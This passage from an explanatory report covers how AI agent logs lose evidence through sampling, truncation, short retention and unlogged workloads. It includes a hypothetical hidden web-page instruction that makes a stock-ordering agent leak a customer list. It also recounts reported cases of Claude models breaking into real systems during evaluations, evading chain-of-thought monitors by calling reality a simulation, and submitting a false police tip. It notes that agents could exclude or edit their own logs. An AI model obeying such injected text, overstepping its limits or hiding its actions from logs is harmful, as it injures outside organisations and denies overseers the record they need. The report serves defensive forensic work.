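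A model that scores each finished run could replace fixed rules, but current detectors are unreliable. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different methods tell failed runs from successful ones when given the complete trace. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method scored 0.850 on software tasks but only 0.665 on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. An operator who kept only the most suspicious customer-service runs would lose many of the failures.

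Tail sampling works when something checks the outcome. In Zhu and Pu's *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), each simulated workflow ended by comparing the record the agents had changed with the one they should have changed. Models could then detect almost every failure from metadata alone. The shop could likewise compare each payment's destination with the account on file and keep every trace with a mismatch. But someone has to anticipate the attack to write that rule.

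Waiting longer to decide which runs to keep helps only if a symptom appears in time. Hindsight, the system that Zhang, Xie and colleagues built, records everything in each machine's memory and sends a trace to storage only when a program detects a problem. It caught 99 to 100 per cent of the marked cases at every load they tested. But its default memory holds about a minute of data, so the customer's complaint on day 45 would come too late to save the trace.

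Automated diagnosis can be more accurate with fewer traces. *Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary tail samplers can discard a trace with a success status and normal latency even though it contains a critical error message. The paper's own sampler reads those messages and favours unusual traces. With 1 per cent of the traces, one diagnosis tool named the right cause first in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent with all of them. But the test used faults injected into a web service, each of which affected many requests, and the tool had to find the cause of the fault, not reconstruct a particular request. An operator can also get this benefit without deleting anything, by keeping all the traces and giving the diagnosis tool a selection.

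### Sampling by risk class

A third method sets the rate by how much harm a run could do. If a tenth of the shop's runs can pay out money, the shop could keep all of those and 1 per cent of the others. It would store 10.9 per cent of its runs, including every refund.

Standard tools can already do this. A head sampler can choose which runs to record by the agent's name or web address. OpenTelemetry's tail sampler can set different rates for different services, and its manual includes an "escape hatch" rule that keeps any trace containing a span with a particular attribute. If the shop had used this rule and attached the attribute to every call to the payment tool, the sampler would have kept the trace of the refund run even though nothing looked wrong.

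Somebody has to assign the classes and keep them up to date. The method fails when a run does more harm than its class suggests. An agent that answers questions about deliveries might seem harmless, but a planted instruction could make it reveal another customer's address. It is therefore safer to classify an agent by the tools and data it can reach than by its intended task.

Missing or false labels can also make the rule fail. The same manual describes an attribute that excludes a trace regardless of the other rules, which is useful for discarding routine health checks. If an agent could set that attribute, it could keep its own run out of the log.

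### What current tools advise

The makers of several monitoring tools, including Sentry, now advise against sampling agent runs at all. Honeycomb tells customers to keep all telemetry from generative AI and sample the rest. It argues that AI telemetry is usually a small share of the total and can't grow without limit, because every span corresponds to a model call the customer has already paid for. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* also recommends full tracing of agents.

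Galileo's *The Hidden Cost of Sampling in Agent Observability* argues that sampling relied on ordinary traces being interchangeable, and that agent traces are not. Galileo stands to gain from full coverage, but the list prices in the previous section support its argument about cost.

If full tracing is too expensive, Sentry suggests recording a few details of every model call, such as the model's name, token counts, duration and status. For the refund, these details would not show where the money went.

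A common compromise is to keep all the traces that look bad and a fraction of those that look good. *Sampling Bias in Agent Traces* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends keeping every run above a cost threshold, every run that a judge scores poorly, and 1 to 5 per cent of the healthy, cheap ones. This makes sense for debugging because it favours the runs that are likely to show problems, but it means the refund run, which looked healthy and cheap, has at most a 5 per cent chance of being kept in an audit log.

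Under OpenTelemetry's general advice, the shop would also keep everything. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces a second, particularly if most are healthy and similar. It says operators with tens of small traces a second or fewer may want to avoid sampling. The shop handles ten thousand refunds a day, or about one every nine seconds. Agent traces are not small, so the comparison is imperfect, but the shop is far below either threshold. OpenTelemetry also advises against sampling where regulation prohibits dropping data, unless the operator can send the unsampled traces to cheap storage.

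### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured how many agent failures operators miss at different sampling rates. The closest evidence comes from ordinary web services. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined tracing at Alibaba, where one large shopping system generated about 20 petabytes of traces a day and the company combined head and tail sampling to reduce the cost. Over 30 days, 27 per cent of the traces that engineers looked up were missing because the sampler had discarded them. In one case, analysts needed traces of specific requests from four days earlier, and nobody could have known at the time which requests to keep.

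That figure may be too low for agent investigations. Engineers often look up traces because of an error or a delay, which tail rules tend to keep, but a customer may complain about a run that looked normal. To test this, researchers could apply each sampling rule to the 1,036 complete traces used by CatchBench, which come from runs with known outcomes, and count the failures that each rule discards.

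## Truncation: recording runs without their full content

An operator who keeps every run can still lose evidence through truncation, where the log has an entry for each step but the software has cut or omitted some of the content. Anyone who only counts the entries will think the log is complete.

### Content that the defaults leave out

OpenTelemetry's conventions for agent spans make recording the system prompt and chat history opt-in. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which cover individual model and tool calls, also make recording the model's output and each tool call's arguments and result opt-in. A default trace of the $180 refund would therefore identify the payment tool but omit the amount and the destination account.

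The conventions leave content capture off by default because of high storage costs, regulatory requirements and the need for separate access rules for operational data and user data. An earlier version, which CNCFStack mirrors, also listed as a reason that sending large amounts of data could slow the application or cause other performance problems. Content capture was still opt-in in August 2026, according to TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure.

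Developers can turn on content recording, but OpenTelemetry considers recording content directly on spans best suited to environments where the volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it, such as pre-production. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span.

Without tool results, an investigator may be unable to tell a model's mistake from a bad source. tianpan.co's *Agent Incident Forensics* gives the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which quoted a refund policy that other pages of the airline's website contradicted. If the log contains the text the chatbot retrieved, an investigator can check whether the policy was in it. Without that text, the investigator may not know whether the model invented the policy or the search returned the wrong document.

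### Length limits

Even when an operator turns on content capture, a length limit may cut the text. By default, OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* sets no maximum length for the value of an attribute (a named field on a span). But if an operator sets a maximum, the software must cut longer strings, according to the rule that MrAlias (2024), a contributor to the project, quotes in a code change.

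The service that receives the data may have its own limit. The monitoring company New Relic truncates strings longer than 4,095 characters and creates an error record to help the customer find the cause. Observe, another monitoring company, warns that an attribute with a very large value may be missing altogether.

Suppose the shop also has an agent that orders stock. It opens a supplier's web page to check a price, and the harness passes all 50 KB of the page to the model but logs only the first 4 KB. About 30 KB into the page, in white text on a white background, somebody has hidden an instruction to email the shop's customer list to an outside address. The model obeys. The log then contains these steps:

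1. The agent opens the supplier's page. The recorded text consists of a menu, a cookie notice and the first few products.
2. The agent opens the customer list.
3. The agent emails the list to an address that appears nowhere else in the log.

The log doesn't show why the agent leaked the list. The model may have malfunctioned, or the missing 46 KB may have contained an instruction to leak it. If the shop concludes that the model malfunctioned, it might replace the model and keep using the supplier's page. Reopening the page may not help, because its owner could have removed the instruction by then. The model's reasoning might mention the instruction, if the provider makes that reasoning available in full.

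The log keeps 8 per cent of the page, so it would include a randomly placed instruction about 8 per cent of the time. But an attacker who suspects a limit can put harmless text first to push the instruction beyond the cutoff. A log that kept the first and last 2 KB would also miss this instruction.

Token counts can at least show that the log is missing content. At four characters per token, the page adds about 12,500 tokens to the input of the next model call, but the log contains only about 1,000 of them. An investigator who compared the two figures would know that the model had read far more than the log contains, but not what the missing text was.

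The shop saves very little money by cutting the text. If its agents open 10,000 such pages a day, the limit removes 460 MB, which CloudWatch would charge 23 cents to ingest. Size can still be a problem because message content may exceed what a monitoring service accepts in one field, according to OpenTelemetry.

A limit does more damage when the software stores the whole message list as a single string. OpenTelemetry requires the messages to be in the order the model received them, so cutting the string after 4,095 characters keeps the oldest and loses the newest. In a run of 100 turns, nearly every span would contain the same opening text. The model's outputs have their own field, but the later tool results would be lost unless the software also recorded them on the tool spans. OpenTelemetry allows software to shorten each message separately, but does not require it.

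### Kubernetes audit levels

Content can also be missing from the logs of the systems an agent changes. Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, which manages programs across a group of machines called a cluster. People and programs change the cluster by sending requests to its API server, which can keep an audit log of these requests.

An administrator writes a policy, a list of rules that determines how much the server records about each request. Kubernetes' *Auditing* defines four levels of recording, and the first rule that matches a request sets its level. In the table, an agent sends a request that stops work on a job by setting its number of parallel workers to zero.

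| Level | What the server records | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Metadata | The account, time, resource and type of action | This account modified this job at 14:02 |
| Request | The metadata and the body of the request | It set the number of workers to zero |
| RequestResponse | The metadata, the request and the server's response | It set the number to zero, and the job then had this configuration |

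None of these entries contains the old number of workers. If the agent looked up the job before changing it, only the highest level, RequestResponse, would have recorded the configuration it received, because that information was in the server's response, which the Request level omits.

Kubernetes can also truncate long audit entries, but this feature is off by default. Auditing uses extra memory on the API server, and the amount depends on the configuration.

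### What the Kubo team could not reconstruct

In November 2026, a company described losing evidence in this way. Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) is a vendor's own account, on a blog that also promotes Captain.AI, Hexabase's platform for AI agents.

The team had just started running an AI agent on an in-house cluster with K3s, a lightweight version of Kubernetes. It noticed signs that the agent had acted on the cluster's resources and wanted to know whether the agent had made an unintended configuration change. The audit log recorded only which service account (an identity that programs use) had called the API and when, so the team could not tell what the agent had been trying to do or how it had decided on the operation.

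Kubo identifies two causes. The first is that the audit policy did not record the content of requests. At the Metadata level, a log can show that an agent updated a program's specification, but not which field it changed or to what value. Kubo points out that when a person types the commands, investigators can compare the audit log with that person's work logs. For an agent, the equivalent would be a transcript with the arguments of every tool call. To show that K3s can record the missing content, Kubo cites an example from Rancher, a cluster management tool, that raises the level to RequestResponse.

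The second cause is that several agent tasks shared a service account or reused the same access token, so the log listed them all under one name. A higher audit level could have shown the team exactly what had changed, but not which task had changed it. Philogene (2026), in *How to Let AI Agents Deploy to Kubernetes Without Losing Audit Trails*, warns that nobody can add an identity to audit events after the server has written them. Giving each agent its own account takes some administrative work but hardly any storage.

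It is only an inference that Kubo lost the content because of cost. Kubo writes that "many clusters" stay close to the Metadata level to limit log volume and storage costs, but does not give this as the reason for its own choice. Kubo also describes its policy as a default, whereas Kubernetes logs no events until someone supplies a policy. K3s' *CIS Hardening Guide* explains that K3s leaves auditing off because users' requirements differ, and it offers a starter policy that records only metadata. A team that copied this policy would have had the same gap without considering storage costs.

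Recording full requests and responses would probably have answered Kubo's question about the configuration change, but not explained why the agent made it, because the API server never receives the agent's prompt. ARMO, a security vendor, makes the same point about cloud providers' audit logs, which can show that an agent's account called a model but not the prompt behind the call.

Two months earlier, Kubo's *Your AI Agent Is Running on K3s, But You Have No Idea* (2026) had recommended using OpenTelemetry's conventions to find out why an agent called a tool. But with the default settings, a team that followed this advice would record the call without the messages that led to it.

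### Summaries that replace earlier context

A model's context window limits how much text it can process at once. When a run nears this limit, many harnesses shorten the message list. According to tianpan.co, some replace older messages with a summary every few turns and discard the originals, while others trim tool results that are too large.

If the harness discards the originals before anything else has saved them, the summary is the only record of the early part of the run. Suppose the refund agent had handled a long complaint, and the harness had condensed the planted note to "customer's refund account ends in 9031". An investigator would find a plain statement of fact, with no sign that it came from a note rather than from the order. The attacker's wording, which might have identified the text as an attack, would be gone. (A transcript can also have gaps for accidental reasons, such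 as a container reset.)

A log that contains only the original messages can be misleading too. Suppose the customer asks in turn 3 for a replacement coat instead of a refund, the summary after turn 20 omits the request, and the agent issues a refund in turn 30. A reader of this log would conclude that the agent had ignored the customer, although the request was no longer in its input.

tianpan.co therefore recommends saving exactly what the harness sent to the model at every turn, after any shortening. This is reliable, but it brings back the repeated copies that made the log of a 100-turn run so large. The harness could instead save each message once, each summary once, and a note of which messages the summary replaced. An investigator could then rebuild the input for any turn. If the harness wrote a 2,000-token summary after turns 20, 40, 60 and 80, the summaries would add 8,000 tokens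 to a log of 210,000, or about 4 per cent. The notes would have to cover every change, including trimmed tool results and any text that the harness adds itself.

Harnesses shorten the context to fit the model's limit, not to reduce the cost of logs. Discarding the originals is a separate step, and it may be an oversight by developers who thought of the message list as working memory rather than as evidence.

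### Secrets and personal data

One good reason to keep some content out of a log is that tool results can include passwords, access tokens and home addresses, and copying them gives a thief another place to find them. The engineering team in the CNCF post considers it "non-negotiable" to remove personal data from the audit trail, because people will search the trail during incident reviews. The team redacts sensitive tool outputs before logging them. Redaction removes or masks particular values and can leave the rest of the text intact.

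The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes recommended security settings, gives privacy and storage as reasons to limit Kubernetes audit logs. Aqua Security's *3.2 Logging* reproduces its advice to record only metadata for requests that involve Secrets (stored passwords and keys), ConfigMaps (stored settings) and TokenReviews (checks of access tokens), to avoid logging sensitive data. Tenable's *3.2.1 Ensure that a minimal audit policy is created* reproduces another part of the guidance, which warns that large logs could fill the disk and make the cluster's machines unavailable.

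An operator that truncates logs only to save money would keep the full text if storage were free, so compression or a cheaper store may be enough. An operator that truncates them for privacy, perhaps because the text contains a customer's medical history, would still need redaction, stricter access rules or a short retention window. A length limit protects privacy badly. For example, a 4 KB limit would keep a password near the start of a 50 KB tool result and delete the 46 KB of harmless text after it.

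Limiting log volume and keeping secrets out of the log can require different rules within one policy. To limit volume, Philogene, whose company Qovery sells a platform for deploying software, suggests recording full requests and responses for the agent's account and only metadata for everyone else. But if the agent read a stored password, the sample policy would copy it into the log. An administrator can prevent this by putting a metadata-only rule for Secrets at the top, because the first matching rule applies. CIS advises extending that rule to ConfigMaps, but then if the agent changes a setting stored in one, the log will not contain the new value.

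Redaction can destroy evidence as well. If a filter replaces every bank account number with the word "account", the log of the refund no longer shows that the money went to a different account from the one on the order. The shop could keep the last four digits, or always replace a given number with the same code. The code should depend on a secret key, because otherwise a thief could compute the code for every possible account number and look for a match.

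The log should mark every cut, whatever the reason for it. An entry such as "tool result, 50,000 characters, last 46,000 removed by length limit" takes up only a few dozen bytes. With that entry, the investigator in the stock-ordering case would know to consider the supplier's page before blaming the model.

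## Retention: deleting logs before incidents are found

A complete log is no use if the operator deletes it before anyone needs it. The shop kept transcripts for only 30 days, so it had already deleted the transcript of the $180 refund when the customer complained on day 45.

### Detection lag and the retention window

Call the detection lag T and the retention window R. An investigator will find the log only if T is no longer than R, so the share of incidents with surviving logs is

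P(T ≤ R).

An operator needs to keep logs for a few days longer than it takes to discover an incident, because stopping their deletion also takes time. If logs were deleted after 30 days, and an investigator opened a case on day 28 but spent three days finding out who could switch off the deletion job, the log would be deleted before anyone could save it.

How much a longer retention window helps depends on how incidents are discovered. Some have a symptom that somebody could notice on any day, such as a missing refund. Suppose the chance of noticing is the same every day and the average lag between incident and discovery is 60 days. If logs are kept for R days, the share of these incidents discovered before their logs are deleted is 1 − e^(−R/60), which is 39 per cent for a 30-day window, 78 per cent for 90 days and 95 per cent for 183 days.

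Other incidents have no symptom that reaches the operator, who can find them only by reviewing old logs. If the operator does this every M days, the lag between an incident and the next review is equally likely to be anything from 0 to M days. If logs are kept for R days, and R is less than M, the operator will still have logs for a share R/M of these incidents. An operator that reviews its logs twice a year but deletes them after 30 days would have logs for 16 per cent of them. To have logs for all of them, it has to keep logs for the interval between reviews plus the time a review takes.

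A short retention window also shortens the lag an operator measures between an incident and its discovery, which makes the window look adequate. In the 60-day example, an operator that discovered incidents only through its logs, and deleted those logs after 30 days, would see an average lag of 14 days and might well conclude that 30 days was more than enough.

### How long recent incidents went unnoticed

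On 9 September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases that year in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One happened in January, and the company found it in August. The earliest of the other three date to April, and the company found them on 24 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

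In a separate case, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder on 18 July. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement reported in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The table also includes the OpenAI agent that gained access to an Australian government portal in June. Where a source gives only the month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible lag.

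| Incident | Lag in days | Log after a 30-day window | After 90 days | After 183 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January break-in, found by Anthropic in August | 182 to 242 | Deleted | Deleted | Almost certainly deleted |
| Earliest April break-in, found by Anthropic on 24 July | 85 to 114 | Deleted | Deleted, unless it happened after 24 April | Kept |
| False police tip, found by Anthropic | 72 | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
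| False police tip, reported to the police | 81 | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
| Australian portal, reported to the agency | 84 | Deleted | Kept | Kept |

A 30-day window would have been too short in every case. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk systems. Even keeping logs for about that long, 183 days, would have preserved the January transcript only if the break-in happened at the very end of January and Anthropic found it at the very start of August.

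The table can't provide a general estimate of P(T ≤ R) because it contains only incidents that somebody eventually found and made public, mostly at one company. It also leaves out quick detections, such as the incident the UK AI Security Institute contained within an hour. But Anthropic is far better equipped to search its logs than most operators, and its lags still ranged from ten weeks to at least six months.

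### Anthropic's review of its transcripts

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but in the tests where the break-ins happened, a misconfiguration had left the connection open. On the first day of the review, Anthropic found transcripts that suggested internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day, it had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

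The company told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected the break-ins, which might never have been discovered without the transcripts. The organisations then needed their own logs to check what Claude had done to their systems. For the April break-ins, they needed logs from 88 to 117 days earlier.

This first review missed an incident. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. It then searched the overlooked set and found the January break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic could correct the incomplete review because it still had the transcripts.

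Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subagents, which are agents that other agents start. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent.
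2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The first stage made the second affordable. If the average transcript has 10,000 tokens, which is only a guess, reading all 481 million transcripts at Claude Opus 5.5's discounted list price would cost about $9.6 million, while reading the 9.2 million would cost about $184,000.

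A scan for web addresses, like the rules of a tail sampler, finds only what somebody thought to look for. But Anthropic still had the other 472 million transcripts and could search them again with a different filter.

These transcripts were kept, but nobody read them in time. The April transcripts were about three months old at the time of the review, and the January ones were older. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular, the partner that built the tests, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, and calls the review "a detailed account of how expensive knowing is". Such duties could discourage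 a company from looking for incidents.

Anthropic has since tried to shorten the lag. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If it always worked, old transcripts would matter much less.

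But monitors can miss incidents too. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the break-ins, the ones that block actions in real time caught them reliably. One set that reads a model's chain of thought after the run would have missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and these monitors accepted that description.

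### What the old transcripts changed

Because it had kept the transcripts, Anthropic could also correct its first explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude's chain of thought regularly referred to the real internet as simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

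Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers took a transcript up to a chosen step, edited what the model had seen and ran the model again from there. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

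To resample a run, the researchers needed its complete text up to the step where they restarted it. If Anthropic had deleted logs after 30 days, it would have had no transcript of the April or January break-ins to restart from. The company would also have had little to give METR, whose agreement with Anthropic includes access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

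The transcript behind the false tip was only five days old when Anthropic began its review. Nobody found it for another 67 days.

On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a test that required it to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site that collects information on unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's form as a witness who remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near a street mentioned on the page. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

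Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic's review began with the cybersecurity tests and reached lower-risk ones, including this one, last. That order is reasonable when there is too much to read, but it means that the last transcripts must be kept for the whole review. With a 30-day retention window, Anthropic would have deleted the transcript of this test on 17 August, while it was still investigating.

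The scan of 481 million transcripts doesn't seem to have brought the tip to anyone's attention either, since Anthropic published the results on 9 September and dates the tip's discovery to 28 September. This isn't very surprising, because the scan was for break-ins and the model had submitted a public form on a site it was allowed to visit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip, rates it and similar cases as significantly less severe than the break-ins.

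The police had their own record of the tip but no reason to look at it, because their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department learned of the tip from Anthropic and then found it in the website's tip records. Novaknown adds that the notification email was still in the spam folder. Many email services empty that folder after about a month, so the department was fortunate to have either record after 81 days.

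Nine of those 81 days passed after Anthropic found the tip. The company says it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The time one organisation spends checking before it notifies another uses up part of the second organisation's retention window, and the first usually doesn't know how long that window is.

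Reviewing old transcripts also did not prevent new incidents. According to press reports that Novaknown summarises, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form. They submitted one in May and the other 19 in August, when the review was already under way.

### How long providers and tools keep records

An operator that keeps no log of its own may not be able to get one from its model provider, because the provider may have already deleted it. The shop's provider, for example, would have received the whole planted note, but it might not still have it when a customer complains on day 45. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) gives OpenAI's default retention for its API as 30 days. Customers with zero-data-retention terms have asked the provider not to store the content of their requests at all, often for good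 reasons, so their own log may be the only one.

OpenAI keeps the 30-day copy mainly to detect abuse of its models. It was never meant as an archive for customers.

Tracing services and coding agents have their own default retention periods. In 2025, LangSmith, LangChain's tracing service, kept ordinary traces for 14 days and offered 400 days at a higher price. Datadog's list price for indexed log entries covers 15 days of retention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stored its transcripts on the developer's own computer and in 2025 deleted them after 30 days unless the developer changed a setting. Under that default, if the agent introduced a security flaw in March and somebody exploited it in May, the transcript of the change would be gone, although the changed code would still be there. CloudWatch keeps logs indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. The same transcript could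 therefore be kept for two weeks or indefinitely, depending on the service, without anyone having chosen the period.

Storage prices hardly justify the short default retention periods. If the shop's agents make 10,000 runs a day and each transcript is 0.84 MB, as in the 100-turn example without the repeated copies, the shop adds 8.4 GB a day.

| Retention window | Data stored | Object storage, per month | CloudWatch storage, per month |
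|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 252 GB | $4 | $8 |
| 90 days | 756 GB | $11 | $23 |
| 183 days | 1,537 GB | $23 | $46 |
| 365 days | 3,066 GB | $46 | $92 |

Ingesting the data into CloudWatch costs about $126 a month, however long the logs are kept. Extending retention from 30 to 183 days adds $38 a month before compression. An operator that keeps its traces in a service with an expensive long-retention tier might pay much more, but it can avoid most of that cost by exporting the text to cheap storage.

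Old logs also have to remain understandable. Darinor recommends recording the versions of the log format, harness and model with every entry, because otherwise nobody may be able to interpret the log six months later.

### Privacy reasons for deleting logs

Privacy is a much stronger reason than cost to delete logs early. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires (storage limitation), but it doesn't set a number of days. Investigating incidents is a legitimate purpose, but an operator would have trouble defending a policy of keeping every customer's messages for five years in case one of them matters.

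Keeping logs longer also increases the damage from a breach. If a shop handles 10,000 refunds a day, a thief could steal 300,000 transcripts with a 30-day retention window and 1.83 million with a 183-day window. Each may contain a name, an address and a bank account number. The shop can replace stolen passwords or access tokens once it learns of the theft, but not a customer's medical history.

Anthropic's break-ins illustrate the privacy risk of keeping logs for a long time. Most evaluation transcripts contain invented companies and data, so keeping them should harm nobody. But in one set of runs from around April 2026, Claude extracted a real company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of its production data. The transcripts that proved the break-in presumably also contained some of what Claude took. Anthropic said in July that it could not yet release more than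 one transcript, to protect the organisations affected.

An operator can keep different records for different lengths of time. It could keep test transcripts for years but customers' conversations for only a few months, and keep the amount and destination of each payment for longer than the conversation around it. In the refund case, this would preserve proof that the money went to the wrong account, but not the note that led the agent to send it there.

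Darinor suggests storing a hash of the model's input. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. If the shop hashed each item separately, it could delete the customer note after 90 days and keep the hash. The hash would help only if a copy of the note later turned up, for example in a backup, because the shop could then use it to confirm that the copy matched what the agent had read.

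### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The conflict between keeping evidence and deleting personal data reached a court in 2025, in a dispute over chat logs. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The Times and other news publishers wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and they argued that OpenAI was destroying such evidence whenever it deleted conversations.

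On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and all API customers except those with zero-retention terms, under which OpenAI stored nothing. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

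OpenAI publicly objected to the order on privacy grounds, not because of storage costs. It normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, and the order forced it to break its promise of deletion to people who had no part in the lawsuit. It also argued that the publishers were only speculating that deleted chats would help their case. District judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge to the order in June.

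OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to retain the data it had already set aside and keep preserving the logs of certain accounts that the publishers had identified. For about four and a half months, a retention promise to a very large number of users had depended on a dispute over newspaper articles. An operator that lengthens its retention window takes on some of the same risk, because a court can order it to hand over any log it still has.

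The order could not recover anything that OpenAI had deleted before 13 May. Similarly, an operator with a 30-day retention window can suspend deletion on the day it discovers an incident, but this saves only the last 30 days of logs. In all five rows of the table above, the event happened more than 30 days before it was discovered.

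## Logging that is switched off or never covers some workloads

Keeping logs for longer doesn't help if nothing was logged. Suppose the shop runs twelve agents, logs eleven of them in full and keeps those logs for a year. If the twelfth agent makes the refunds, only the payment company has a record of the $180 payment. Somebody who checked the shop's log would find thousands of complete runs and no sign that an agent was missing.

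Unlogged activity is different from unmonitored activity, though the two are easy to confuse. If an unmonitored agent's transcripts are logged, an investigator can still read them months later, whereas an unlogged agent may leave nothing to read. An agent can also be monitored but not logged, for example if a filter checks every message and blocks the dangerous ones without saving any messages.

### What coding agents record by default

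Companies that give their developers a coding agent often have less of a record of its activity than they might expect. According to their documentation in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI could each export activity records to the employer's own log service through OpenTelemetry, but only after somebody turned the export on. Even then, Claude Code and Codex left out the text of the developer's prompts unless a second setting included it, while Gemini CLI included it by default.

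Codex, like Claude Code, saved its transcripts on the developer's computer, so these runs were logged, but the security team had no copy. In a company with 200 developers, an investigator might have to search 200 laptops, some of which the company may have wiped or replaced since the incident. A local transcript is also easier to tamper with than a central one, because an agent that can run shell commands can usually edit or delete files in the account it runs under, including its own transcript.

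GitHub gives companies an audit log for Copilot, its coding assistant, that covers events such as changes to settings and licences. According to GitHub's documentation, the log does not include the prompts that developers send from their own machines, though a manager who saw "audit log" in a list of features could easily assume that it did.

Cost probably has little to do with these defaults. If 200 developers each started ten runs a day, and each run produced 0.84 MB of text, as in the 100-turn example, CloudWatch would charge 84 cents a day to ingest it. More likely reasons are that an export needs a destination, which only the customer can supply, and that prompts may contain passwords or personal data.

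### Microsoft's paid logs

Some services keep detailed logs only for customers who pay extra. The best-documented case predates today's agents. In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft links to China began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user's identity, so the mail servers treated them as legitimate users.

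In 2023, hackers got into the Microsoft Exchange Online mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major cyberattacks.

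The State Department was the first victim to notice, on 15 June. Its security staff had written a rule that raised an alert on unusual activity in MailItemsAccessed, a log that records access to individual emails. The department had this log only because it paid for Microsoft's premium government licence.

Customers with cheaper licences could not have written the same rule. Microsoft warned one such customer, a human rights organisation, about the intrusion, but Volexity, the security firm helping it, found no trace of the hackers in the available logs. At 2023 commercial list prices, upgrading from Microsoft's E3 licence to E5, which included the detailed log, cost an extra $21 per user per month, or $252,000 a year for 1,000 users. The upgrade also included much more than logs.

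The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture. Most of the errors it identified did not involve customers' logs, but it recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logging in their basic service at no extra charge.

Microsoft had already changed its policy by then. On 19 July 2023, eight days after disclosing the intrusion, it announced that it would give more customers access to detailed logs at no extra cost. It also raised the default retention period for its standard audit logs from 90 to 180 days. In February 2024, it extended the detailed logs to all US federal agencies, whatever their licence.

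Price is therefore a documented reason why some victims had no useful record. Microsoft could drop the charge within days, which suggests that the charge had more to do with selling premium licences than with the cost of storage.

Some AI products have a similar division. OpenAI's Compliance API lets a company export its employees' ChatGPT conversations for review. In 2025, OpenAI offered it on the Enterprise and Edu plans but not on its smaller business plan. A small firm that wanted a central record would have had to change plans or build its own.

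### A setting that turned off two things

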